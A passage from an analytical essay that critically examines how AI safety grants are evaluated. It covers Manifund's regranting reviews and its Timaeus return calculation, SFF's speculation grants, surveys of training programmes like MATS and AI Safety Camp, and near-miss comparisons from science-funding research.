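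Gleave still supported the grant at the time of the review. SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have gained any traction in the EU, and the only one Gleave could think of in France. It also couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money. This is a strong defence by Richardson's own criteria, since regranting is supposed to support organisations that the field's largest funder can't. Richardson noted that SaferAI had several other funders. But the main criticism is that SaferAI might not use the money well, which would worry any funder, not just a regrantor.

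The grant's page records only that the money went on general support and hiring two machine-learning researchers. Richardson had been more comfortable with paying the founder, Siméon Campos, who had been drawing no salary, than with hiring junior staff. In a talk that August, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said he was still running SaferAI and that it had helped write the technology company G42's risk-management framework. By May 2026 an OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, listed him as founder and board member. A change of leader could reflect the strain that Gleave and Richardson feared, or a sensible response to it.

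SaferAI has survived. The International AI Safety Report (Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) lists SaferAI researcher Malcolm Murray as one of three chapter leads. Murray already headed SaferAI's research when Gleave made the grant, so the credit reflects well on the organisation but doesn't show what the extra $100,000 added.

### When regrantors fund their own organisations

Richardson argues that donors who admire Hendrycks's work at the Center for AI Safety can give to the center directly, while donors who trust him to spot good work elsewhere need a regranting programme. When Hendrycks gives the second group's money to his own center, they end up funding something they could have funded without Manifund.

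Another problem is that Hendrycks, the regrantor, was on the project's team, and the regrantor's judgement is the main check on whether a project is worth the money. He disclosed that he would be advising the project, and the proposal named him as a team member and the center's director. Disclosure lets readers discount his enthusiasm, but it doesn't give them an independent opinion of the project.

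A ban on funding friends and colleagues would go too far, because regranting depends on personal knowledge. Hubinger's history with Hoogland was a reason to trust his recommendation, but it may also have made him too generous. Other regrantors have found ways to manage conflicts of interest without a ban. Becker had a conflict with a biosecurity team he liked, so he recommended it to another regrantor, who funded the work. Leech, who later became a regrantor, fully funded a new edition of the survey he used to run and stated on Manifund that neither he nor his company would receive any of the money.

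Richardson suggested extra scepticism rather than a ban. Manifund could make that concrete by requiring a second regrantor with no stake in the project to contribute part of the money. For a $250,000 grant, even $10,000 from that regrantor's limited budget would show that an outsider thought the project worth supporting.

### Austin Chen's four warning signs

Chen saw four things that the poor fits had in common:

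- The regrant was for $100,000 or more.
- It went to an established organisation that already had plenty of money.
- Only one regrantor contributed.
- That regrantor was extraordinarily busy.

The last sign matches Manifund's experience in 2023, when it gave five well-known experts budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund found that most of them made fewer grants than people with $50,000 budgets. The experts were in high demand, and even $400,000 was not enough to justify spending much time looking for projects. Much of their money seemed likely to go unspent until Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave made a rush of recommendations in the last weeks of the year. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in December.

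Chen qualified the signs. Most regrants have a single regrantor, so that sign on its own can't distinguish good grants from bad. People are often busy because they are competent, and famous people help Manifund raise money. An established organisation may use an extra dollar better than a new organisation would. Waiting for several regrantors can also delay a grant, as happened with Timaeus, because everyone thought the project was obviously good but hoped somebody else would spend their budget on it.

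The signs come from the three cases they describe, so they need testing on others. WMDP received $190,000 from Hendrycks alone, which gives it at least three of the four signs, but Manifund now presents it as a triumph. The signs may still help find grants that another funder would have made, but a donor who used them to predict failure would have turned down WMDP, one of the programme's best-known successes.

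### How much the review can show

Manifund made 54 grants in 2023 alone, and Richardson does not explain how the six cases were chosen beyond calling some of them favourites. The even split between praise and criticism therefore cannot show what share of the programme's grants succeeded. The dollar figures cannot show this either. The poor fits received $550,000 of the $739,200 in the review, or about three-quarters, but they were expected to be larger because size was one of the reasons for criticising them.

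The praised projects were also further along. Timaeus and ChinaTalk had received their first regrants in 2023, and Leech's survey was finished, while the three criticised grants were only a few months old. Richardson could describe what the praised projects had achieved, but had to judge the others mostly on the circumstances in which regrantors chose them. If Manifund had waited until 2026, it could have asked all six recipients the same questions about results.

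Richardson called the verdicts "low-confidence, hot takes", and Manifund published them while asking readers to fund the 2025 programme. Manifund also needed the goodwill of several people under review. The field is small, and a staff member who writes a harsh review may soon have to work with its subject. Manifund's 2025 regrantors included Leech, Becker and Nanda, and it had asked Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch to join them. In 2026, its *Who we'd like as regrantors* listed Hoogland and Schneider among the people Manifund hoped to recruit.

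Manifund showed some courage in criticising three grants totalling more than half a million dollars. Bergal's list of great LTFF grants, by comparison, included no failures. Manifund also printed the objections of Hendrycks and Gleave, so readers could see where the people involved disagreed. Its choice of standard probably made the criticism easier, because telling grantees they should have got their money from another funder is much less painful than telling them they wasted it.

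## Manifund's 2026 estimate of the return on an early grant

Richardson's review criticised as many regrants as it praised. A year later, Manifund wrote almost entirely about successes. It published a list of its best early grants with an appeal for $2 million to $5 million. In a separate post, it calculated that one of those grants, to Timaeus, had more than paid back the cost of the whole regranting programme.

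### The six hits

The list in the fundraising post by Manifund (2026) has six entries, one of which combines two grants.

| Entry | Regrants | Date | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | August 2023 | Merged into Resolution, which received $160 million |
| Rob Long | $7,200 | October 2023 | Founded Eleos AI |
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $27,500 | July 2023 | Widely used interpretability tools |
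| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | January 2024 | Standard test in research on making models forget |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | September 2023 to August 2024 | Five full-time staff |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | August to December 2023 | Grew from eight people to about forty |
| Total | $740,700 | | |

The best evidence in the list is that other researchers use what some grantees made. Bloom had worked independently for six months when he received $25,000 for another six. He released SAE Lens, a software library for work on sparse autoencoders. He also partnered with DeepMind on a related project and now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. A doctoral student and an undergraduate used the WMDP money to pay consultants for a set of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge. Use by other researchers is better evidence than a grantee's thanks because they had no obligation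 to adopt either product.

Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, accounts for 45 per cent of the money on the list and is the least convincing entry. Manifund concedes that it is "less exciting than some others", because Apollo had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The hits make up about 14 per cent of the $5.2 million that regrantors have given away, and seven of the 201 projects on Manifund's dashboard. That comparison is a little unfair because the newest grants have not had time to succeed. According to Manifund, the cycle that began in spring 2025 accounts for 146 of the 331 grants and $2.0 million of the money, but none of the hits. The hits received about 24 per cent of the money granted before that cycle. The post does not discuss how the rest of those earlier grants turned out.

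Manifund argues that this doesn't matter, because in hits-based giving "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". One very good grant could justify the whole programme if none of the others did serious harm. But, as with Bergal's list of LTFF successes, readers need to know how large each success was and how much of it was due to the grant. Manifund gives a numerical return for only two of its six entries, Timaeus and Apollo.

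### Asking an AI to rank old grants

The post's author also asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent made by Anthropic, to rank the best regrants in retrospect. The author thought it did "a pretty good job", and the list consists of its top five choices and its eighth.

The agreement between staff and the AI is weak support for the list, because an agent that searches public information will find Manifund's own praise of Timaeus and ChinaTalk, along with news of who raised money later. It will also miss unpublished work, just as Sempere did. A more informative test would have outside experts grade a random sample of the grants without seeing the AI's ranking, then compare the two. AI searches are also cheap enough to check all 331 grants for failures, which no small funder has had the staff time to do.

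Most other published experiments with AI in grantmaking use it to judge proposals rather than results. An earlier Manifund tool, described in *Announcing Manival*, searched the web for information about an applicant and scored the proposal from 0 to 10. One reader tried it on an applicant they were familiar with and found that it had deducted points for missing information about the team's background, although there was plenty. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes how staff compared AI rankings with four years of their own funding decisions. That test measures how well the AI agrees with the funder, whether or not the funder chose well.

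A third experiment, reported in FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, included Timaeus. An AI forecaster considered 18 AI safety proposals at three funding levels each and estimated the chance that outsiders would visibly rely on each project's new work by the end of 2028. The forecasts cost $57 in total. For Timaeus, the estimate was 46 per cent with no donation and 49 per cent with $589,000.

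That sum is, to the nearest thousand dollars, the unfunded part of the $670,000 Timaeus had requested on Manifund. When Timaeus closed the project in August 2026, it wrote that the funded work had stopped more than a year earlier. The forecaster therefore seems to have assessed a donation to a project that was over, probably because its web page was still open. An AI reviewing old grants would have to handle many such pages.

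### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) compares Timaeus to a start-up and its donors to investors. In this comparison, each donor owns some "impact equity", an imaginary share of the credit for the good the organisation does.

| Step | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Money Timaeus raised in 2023 | $599,700 |
| Part that came from Manifund's regrantors | $143,000 |
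| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution in 2026 | $160 million |
| Share of that grant credited to Timaeus | 20%, or $32 million |
| Growth since 2023 ($32 million ÷ $599,700) | 53 times |
| Value of the regrantors' stake ($143,000 × 53) | $7.6 million |
| All regranting to date | $5.2 million |

Dividing one year's fundraising by another's gives a return only under two assumptions, which Manifund states. It treats all donations in a calendar year as a single funding round, and it assumes that donors buy the same fraction of the organisation every year. If that fraction is a tenth, the $599,700 implies that Timaeus was worth $6 million in 2023, and the $32 million implies a value of $320 million in 2026. If the fraction is a fifth, both values halve and the ratio between them is still 53.

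The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced $455,400, nearly all the rest of that year's money, including $29,400 from an allied programme. By the same method, this larger stake would now be worth about $24 million. The method does not adjust for Manifund having given first, although the first investor usually gets a lower price.

The 20 per cent that Manifund gave Timaeus is a guess. Resolution is a non-profit that launched in June 2026 to do theoretical and experimental alignment research, with AI doing much of the work. Four of the seven founders named in its launch post came from Timaeus and three from the UK's AI Security Institute, so a headcount would give Timaeus 57 per cent. Manifund went lower because Resolution's research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, one of the other three, who helped develop the standard method of training models from human feedback at OpenAI and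 DeepMind. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes Resolution as "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" and does not mention Timaeus.

The size of the grant is also less certain than the calculation suggests. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the research needs.

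| Share credited to Timaeus | Stake if Resolution gets $160 million | Stake if it gets only $108 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $12.9 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $5.15 million |
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 5% | $1.9 million | $1.3 million |

With the full grant, the stake covers the programme's $5.2 million cost if Timaeus deserves at least 14 per cent of the credit. With only the guaranteed part, the threshold is just over 20 per cent, and Manifund's own figure is just short of that. Someone could reasonably defend any row of the table. A funder interested in counterfactual impact would ask how much Coefficient Giving would have offered Irving's group without Timaeus. If it would have offered $150 million, Timaeus added $10 million, or about 6 per cent of the full grant.

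Later funding rounds would also have diluted the stake, as with Alexander's imaginary 5 per cent of the ACX start-ups. Timaeus raised money in 2024 and 2025, and the Resolution grant was a third round. If new donors bought 20 per cent each time, the 2023 donors would keep about half of their original share, and the regrantors' $7.6 million would shrink to $3.9 million. For the stake to cover the whole programme, Timaeus would have to sell less than about 12 per cent in each round.

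The merger also accounts for most of the growth. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made two grants worth $3.5 million to Timaeus itself, so all of that money can be credited to Timaeus. That amount is nearly six times what Timaeus raised in 2023, which would make the regrantors' stake worth about $0.8 million before dilution. This is a very good return on $143,000, but less than a sixth of the programme's cost.

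### Money raised as a measure of success

A start-up's investors profit when the company's expected earnings rise, but Resolution's $160 million is money to spend, and any good it might do has yet to happen. Resolution describes its research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail". If they do fail, Coefficient Giving will have spent a large sum that could have gone to other projects, but Manifund's calculation would still show a 53-fold return for the people who backed Timaeus in 2023.

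Resolution acknowledges that experienced AI safety researchers are scarce and that it may be competing with other new organisations for them. A bigger grant raises Manifund's figure but also makes this competition worse.

Later funding is still some evidence. A large funder can talk to the team, read unpublished work and compare it with hundreds of alternatives, which most outside reviewers can't do. Coefficient Giving already knew Timaeus from the 2025 grants when it considered Resolution. But its decision was a forecast, and Resolution reports that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant.

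Money has also become much easier to raise. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. An organisation whose work had not improved could have raised about six times as much by keeping its share of the funding. Adjusting for that would cut the 53-fold return to about ninefold. The adjustment is crude, since funders may be giving more because the projects have improved, but so is comparing sums from 2023 and 2026 without one. Coefficient Giving believes that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years".

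Another weakness of Manifund's estimate for Apollo is that it relies on commercial investment. Manifund believes that Apollo's company raised about $20 million from investors in 2026, implying roughly a tenfold return on the $335,000. Those investors presumably hope to make money, and their confidence in Apollo's commercial prospects, even if justified, doesn't measure how much safer Apollo has made AI.

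In global health, GiveWell has begun publishing "lookbacks," which review grants without relying on later fundraising. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes them as comparisons of actual with expected results and says GiveWell applies the lessons to future grants. AI safety has nothing as countable as malaria nets, but a reviewer could still check what Timaeus had hoped to learn about neural networks by now and ask specialists whether it had learned it.

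### Whether Timaeus needed the regrants

Manifund's calculation credits the regrantors in proportion to the money they gave, which assumes that Timaeus would not have replaced it from another source. Richardson's 2025 review concluded that Timaeus would probably have got its $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund anyway. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* records that Jesse Hoogland posted the project through an open call for proposals, where any funder could have seen it.

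The best reply is that the regrants saved the team months, as Hoogland and Richardson agreed. Manifund values those months highly, citing AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. Safety work that finishes three months sooner could therefore matter a great deal.

A three-month head start in 2023 does not guarantee that anything important in later years also happens three months sooner. Resolution's founders attribute the timing of their project mainly to recent progress in AI. They say that in late 2025 coding agents became good enough to run experiments, and that models began to make real contributions to mathematics soon after. The founders might well have launched in June 2026 even if Timaeus had started later, although Timaeus would then have had less research to bring with it.

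As a rough calculation, suppose the regrants gained Timaeus three of the 34 months between August 2023 and the merger, and that every month contributed equally to the $32 million. The regrants would then deserve credit for about $2.8 million, some 20 times what they cost. They would still have been excellent grants, but their return would not have covered the cost of everything else.

Early support may also have helped Timaeus by signalling its quality to other funders. Hoogland believed it did, and the same effect occurs in science funding. Richardson considered such signals one of the main benefits of regranting. If early support had this effect, the regrants had more counterfactual impact than the months alone suggest, but later funding is weaker evidence of Timaeus's quality. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money partly because Evan Hubinger had, its grant partly reflects his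 judgement, and a reviewer who treats it as independent confirmation counts that judgement twice.

Manifund also chose this case because it had succeeded. It suggests that Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023, measured by money raised later. But if dozens of funders had picked projects at random that year, one of them would still have made the best grant and could have published the same calculation. The past return is still real, but this limits what donors can expect from the next $5 million. Apart from Timaeus, Manifund estimates a return only for Apollo, worth about $3.4 million, which is less than the programme has spent. The case for the regrantors' skill is stronger if it rests on several successful grants together, especially the small early ones to people few funders knew.

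### Rewarding funders who were early

The broader argument of Manifund's Timaeus post is that people who make great early donations should gain more influence over later ones. Manifund complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. In an impact market, early backers could sell their claim on a project's success to a later funder and spend the proceeds on new projects. In one such scheme, which Astral Codex Ten promoted, investors could spend their winnings only on other charities.

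Manifund already applies a looser version of the idea when it looks for regrantors. It says its most obvious candidates are former regrantors who "made grants that looked good", and it recommends Marcus Abramovitch partly because he backed Timaeus, Bloom and Apollo early.

A commenter on the EA Forum, where Manifund (2026) also posted the calculation, proposed a simpler reward. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gives it $500,000, then $50,000 of the larger grant would go back to the small funder. Small funders now have reason to avoid projects that a bigger funder would support anyway. Under this rule they would seek out those projects, because they could get them started months earlier and recover their money. The commenter thought this would be useful if small funders are faster and achieve more per dollar.

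The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, has a working scheme of this kind. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people called Speculators had a combined budget of roughly $20 million in early 2025, up from $4 million at the start. They can approve a grant within a week or so, and a panel judges their choices in the fund's next regular round. The fund explains the rules with an imaginary Speculator, Alice:

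1. Alice has a budget of $200,000. She recommends a $50,000 grant to the Beta Institute, leaving her $150,000.
2. The panel later decides how much Beta should get in total. The fund subtracts the $50,000 from that amount and pays the rest. If the panel recommends less than $50,000, Beta keeps what it has and gets no more.
3. The panel's valuations, excluding any by Alice, show how good the $50,000 grant was compared with the best dollar in the round. In the example they make it worth $33,000.
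4. Tallinn decides how generously to refill the Speculators' budgets. At three times the assessed value, Alice gets $99,000 and her budget rises to $249,000.

Alice gains only more say over where the fund's money goes, and never receives any of it herself. If the panel had valued her grant at $10,000, she would have got back $30,000 and ended with $180,000. She loses nothing by supporting a project that the panel would have funded anyway, which removes one cause of funder chicken.

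### What the speculation grants' results show

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes each speculation grant beside the panel's later recommendation. The figures below come from its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Round | Speculation money within the panel's recommendations | Money above them | Share within |
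| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $3.99 million | $0.85 million | 82% |
| 2025 | $7.08 million | $0.59 million | 92% |

Timaeus did well in both rounds. It received speculation grants of $40,000 and then $70,000, and the panels recommended $343,000 and then $276,000, though most of the $276,000 depended on Timaeus raising money elsewhere.

These percentages make the Speculators look better than they should. A speculation grant is now the usual way into a round, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Many of these grants are for only $10,000 or $20,000, so almost any recommendation exceeds them. The totals in both columns also appear to leave out applicants that got a speculation grant and then no recommendation, because in 2025 the seven listed organisations that had received more than the panel recommended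 account for the entire $0.59 million.

Speculators sometimes gave far more than the panel recommended. In 2024 one Australian university laboratory received $480,000 in speculation money, and the panel recommended $32,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had received $260,000 when that year's panel recommended $53,000. A year later it had received another $235,000, and the panel recommended $85,000. The rules allow a Speculator to knowingly spend budget on something the panel is unlikely to value.

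A low recommendation doesn't show that the Speculator was wrong, either. In 2023, seven of the 12 speculation grants were bigger than the amount the fund's panel later recommended from the same source. The gap was largest for the training programme now called MATS, which had received $885,000 when the panel recommended $48,000. Part of the gap arose because an allied programme had already recommended about $298,000 for MATS. MATS is also on Asya Bergal's list of great LTFF grants, and Manifund uses it as its example of a project whose first donation was worth far more than a donation today.

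The panel evaluates projects within months, usually long before they have produced much, so Speculators earn bigger budgets by predicting what the panel will like. Five of the nine panel evaluators the fund named in 2025 were also on its public list of Speculators. The fund ignores their valuations of their own grants, but they still judge one another's.

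## Judging career grants without a comparison group

Reviewers can't judge a grant meant to start a career after only a few months. The work someone produces during an upskilling grant usually matters less than their work over the next ten years, so reviewers look up where the person works now.

In the 2023 forum exchange about the LTFF's upskilling grants, the questioner wanted to know the success rate because it would affect how often they recommended this route to others, and they knew other grantmakers who wanted the figure too. The fund's representative replied that the fund had taken "some lightweight measures" internally and thought the grants were often pretty useful, both for speeding people up and for getting them into impactful work. That work could be inside or outside the area they had studied, so the standard is easy to meet. The representative added that the fund had little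 evidence from several years after the grants, because it had been making them for only a year or two. When the questioner pointed to one from early 2019, the representative agreed that only making them in large numbers was recent.

Another participant thought upskilling grants were among the easiest AI grants to assess after two to five years. It is easy to find out where most recipients work, but much harder to tell whether the grant helped them get those jobs.

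### How a career becomes a rating

A reviewer usually starts with the grantee's job title and employer, which most people put online. The reviewer may then add a list of publications or ask an expert to score the grantee's work.

A job title is little guide to what somebody works on at a company that builds advanced AI. A "research engineer" there might test models for dangerous behaviour or make them more powerful. When the training programme MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, people on companies' safety teams generally ticked "working/interning on AI alignment/control". Some also ticked the box for capabilities, meaning work that makes models more powerful. MATS first reported that 7 per cent of respondents worked on capabilities. It later corrected this to 1.4 per cent, after removing two people who had not finished the programme in time and two who had answered late. With the late answers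 included, the figure would be 4 per cent.

Reviewers who agree about what a grantee does may still disagree about whether it helps. In the comments on Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 training programmes, someone from MATS mentioned a serious dispute over whether training models from human feedback has been good or bad for safety. If a grantee learned that technique and went on to improve it at an AI company, one reviewer could count this as a success and another as a harm. Defenders of training programmes sometimes reply that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities, so an extra person matters more there. That may justify a programme as a whole, but it doesn't help reviewers judge an individual grantee.

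"Independent researcher" is also hard to interpret as a career outcome. It covered 29 per cent of the MATS respondents, and independent researchers often live on small grants. A funder who counts independent research as a good outcome may therefore be counting people whom it has simply funded again. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful.

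Publications are easier to count, but they vary in quality. The most common kind among MATS alumni was a LessWrong post, which doesn't need a journal editor's approval. An expert can correct for this by reading the work, though in a small field the expert will often already know the author's reputation, which could bias the assessment. People who go into government may publish nothing, so a publication count can miss their work.

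Even an accurate rating doesn't show what the person would have done without the grant. Funders try to pick able, determined people, who are also the most likely to have entered the field without one.

### The surveys of training programmes

No survey of the LTFF's upskilling grantees is public, and there seems to be none for a similar programme at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* records $6.76 million for individuals from 2022 to 2024. The closest quantitative evidence comes from three other sources. Holton and Yagudin (2024), of Arb Research, assessed AI Safety Camp. MATS has surveyed its alumni at least twice. Coefficient Giving has asked people in or near the field what influenced their careers. Asya Bergal, the LTFF's former chair, who now makes grants at Coefficient Giving, reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity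 building work*.

| Evidence | People covered | Main result | What people said about the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Camp, survey | 24 replies, about 10% | 17 work on AI safety, at least on the side | 4 called the camp pivotal, 8 a nudge |
| AI Safety Camp, career search | 101 participants in three camps | 8 plausibly changed direction | Not asked |
| MATS, 2024 | 72 replies, 46% | 78% work on alignment | 78% said a publication possibly or probably depended on MATS |
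| MATS, 2025 | 123 replies, no response rate | 64% of the 106 analysed had published since | Asked how MATS had helped |
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 | 329 people, no response rate | 60% named a programme it funds among their top four influences | No result reported |

The assessment of AI Safety Camp is the most careful of these. As well as using replies, Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from three camps. They found 21 who had first published on AI after the camp, not counting camp projects and follow-on work. Removing those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left 8. From this they estimated, with 70 per cent confidence, that 5 to 10 per cent of future participants would become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Sampling error alone gives 8 out of 101 a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 per cent.

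The filter could be wrong in both directions. Some people with research experience might never have turned to safety without the camp, and some beginners were already moving towards safety, since the camp draws people interested in the subject. Still, the search gives a rough idea of how misleading a survey can be. Among those who replied to the survey, 4 in 24 (17 per cent) called the camp pivotal, though another passage of the assessment gives 5. That is twice the rate in the search, but the numbers are so small that the difference could be chance. If none of the people who didn't reply had changed direction because of the camp, the rate would be 1.6 per cent.

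Holton and Yagudin were commissioned by the camp's organisers, so it counts in their favour that they published that lowest figure too. Arb's two directors had also attended the camp, and they and the organisers commented on the draft. Holton, who investigated independently, had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, and was surprised by how many people credited it.

Holton and Yagudin also used the LTFF's database to calculate that a year of upskilling cost an average of $53,000, compared with a middle estimate of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher from the camp. They assumed, generously, that every upskilling grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have made it. If one in four did, the cost per new researcher would be $212,000. But the camp comes earlier in a career, as they point out, and the new researchers it produces may need an upskilling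 grant next. In those cases a funder would have to add the two costs instead of comparing them.

In 2024, 46 per cent of MATS alumni responded, which implies a total of about 157 alumni. About 56 respondents said they worked on alignment. The true share would be 36 per cent if none of the non-respondents did, and 90 per cent if all of them did. MATS told a reader that it was separately looking up where each alumnus had ended up, since this was usually public. That would remove most of the uncertainty.

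The survey asked what would have happened without MATS, but only for publications, and MATS combined "possibly" and "probably" in one figure, so readers can't tell which answer was more common. Ten per cent said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023-24 programme also reported what its 63 scholars might have done that winter instead. This is a better question because it concerns a specific alternative in the near term, but an answer about one winter can't show where somebody would have been working three years later.

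Thirty per cent of the 2024 respondents would have come to MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have reached the field anyway. They may also have been willing to come unpaid because they knew that good mentors are hard to find. The result is more troubling for upskilling grants, which usually provide only a stipend. Most MATS alumni rated their mentors and fellow participants as a significant part of the programme's value, and someone studying alone at home has neither. Good results at MATS are therefore weak evidence that upskilling grants work.

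The 2025 survey is harder to use. MATS warns that respondents were mostly engaged, successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound. Its table also puts about 95 per cent of the 106 people at an AI safety organisation and 81 per cent at a frontier lab, a company building the most advanced models, so most must be counted in both categories. The accompanying text gives the first figure as "50–80%+". The publication figures are more plausible. Of the 20 respondents from the three oldest groups in the table, 17 had published, compared with 12 of the 33 from the two newest. Part of that gap must exist because the older groups have had longer to publish, so a reviewer comparing two programmes should compare participants the same length of time after each.

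Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey asked people who already had relevant jobs, or seemed likely to get them, what had influenced them. Without prompting, a quarter listed a university group among their four main influences, and a fifth listed 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. But the survey leaves out people who joined a university group and then went into unrelated work. A programme that influenced 20 of the respondents might have had 50 participants or 5,000.

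Bergal also quotes a recipient of a Coefficient Giving career development grant who later received a fellowship in AI governance. This person said they "probably would've eventually found [their] way into AI governance work regardless", but became useful much faster. If that is typical, a reviewer who asks only where grantees work will credit the grants with whole careers that they only brought forward by a year or two.

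### One career, several funders

Several organisations can also support the same career. Marius Hobbhahn began AI safety research on the side in 2022 with an LTFF grant, paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research. He told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two Apollo founders and four employees among their alumni, and Manifund includes Apollo among its best regrants.

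All of these claims could be true at once. If Apollo needed both the LTFF's grant and MATS, then removing either would have prevented it, so the LTFF and MATS can each correctly claim Apollo as counterfactual impact. A donor who added up the claims would count Apollo twice. Timaeus raises the same problem, because Hoogland thinks MATS sped up its research agenda by more than a year, on top of the months credited to the regrants.

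### The missing comparison

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, found that none of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims about outcomes, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort started. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The commenter from MATS thought the camp had done so because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programmes had less reason to. The commenter also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times and never published the investigations.

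Applicants who narrowly missed a grant make a good comparison group because they are probably much like those who narrowly got one. Selectors can't measure promise finely enough to tell them apart. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers more than once. The average rating hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers was first rated "below average".

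In an invented example, a fund gives $40,000 each to 100 people who want to enter AI safety. Two years later, 60 of them work in the field, and the fund announces a success rate of 60 per cent. But 45 of the 100 rejected applicants who came closest to getting a grant also work in the field.

| | Without the comparison | With the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entrants credited to the grants | 60 | 15 |
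| Share of grantees whose path changed | 60% | 15% |
| Cost per entrant | about $67,000 | about $267,000 |

The grants account for 15 of the 60 percentage points in the fund's success rate, so three-quarters of its successes would probably have happened anyway, though we can't tell from the comparison which ones. The programme might still be worthwhile, because $267,000 could be cheap for a good researcher's whole career.

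The 15-point gap also depends on when someone measures it. If the rejected applicants are slower but keep trying, the gap might shrink to five points after another three years. The grants would then mostly have helped people start earlier. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argues that acceleration is his programme's main purpose. Thomas-Walters replied that this makes the comparison easier, because a reviewer could measure how long each group took to get a first job in the field.

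Some rejected applicants may also have found money elsewhere. If so, the gap between funded and rejected applicants measures how much this fund added, but it understates the effect of a stipend on someone who would otherwise have had no funding.

Also, 15 extra entrants do not always mean 15 extra researchers. If each took a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field hasn't grown. Thomas-Walters found almost no evidence on this from any programme, since collecting it requires asking employers about the other candidates. She cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, so an equally good candidate may well be available for junior posts.

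A commenter who works with the training programme ML4Good worried that its courses exist mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, and that a comparison of applicants near the cut-off would never include them. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible but unproven, and a fund that expects most of its value to come from a few outstanding grantees would need separate evidence about them. The cut-off comparison is most useful for deciding whether to make slightly more or slightly fewer grants.

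### Near-misses in science funding

Researchers who study science funding have made this comparison with thousands of applicants. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used the records of a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs €250,000. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success.) Each competition ranked its applicants and funded everyone above a fixed line. The paper compared the two applicants just above the line with the two just below it.

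| Outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won the early grant collected about €180,000 more in later grants than those who narrowly missed it. But Bol and colleagues found no such gap in publications or citations. The early grant seems to have helped people raise more money without improving their measurable work.

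The gap between narrow winners and narrow losers arose partly because losers stopped applying. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, 44 per cent of the narrow winners and 25 per cent of the narrow losers got one. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent would have won instead of 10. So discouragement accounts for perhaps a third of the gap. For the rest, the first award may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

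This evidence suggests that early grants can change careers, but also that an early award can lead to later grants and job titles even when the research is no better. When a small funder points to its grantees' later funding, as Manifund did with Timaeus, that funding may therefore not show that the early grant led to better research.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth $1.3 million on average. They compared 561 applicants who narrowly won the grant with 623 who narrowly missed it, and the two groups were similar on all 11 characteristics examined. Narrowly missing the grant raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. But the losers who stayed published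 as many papers as the winners, and 16.1% of their papers in the first five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

The losers may have done better than the winners because rejection led the weaker scientists among them to quit. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with poor citation records until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The losers still did better, so the team concluded that failure had improved the scientists who stayed.

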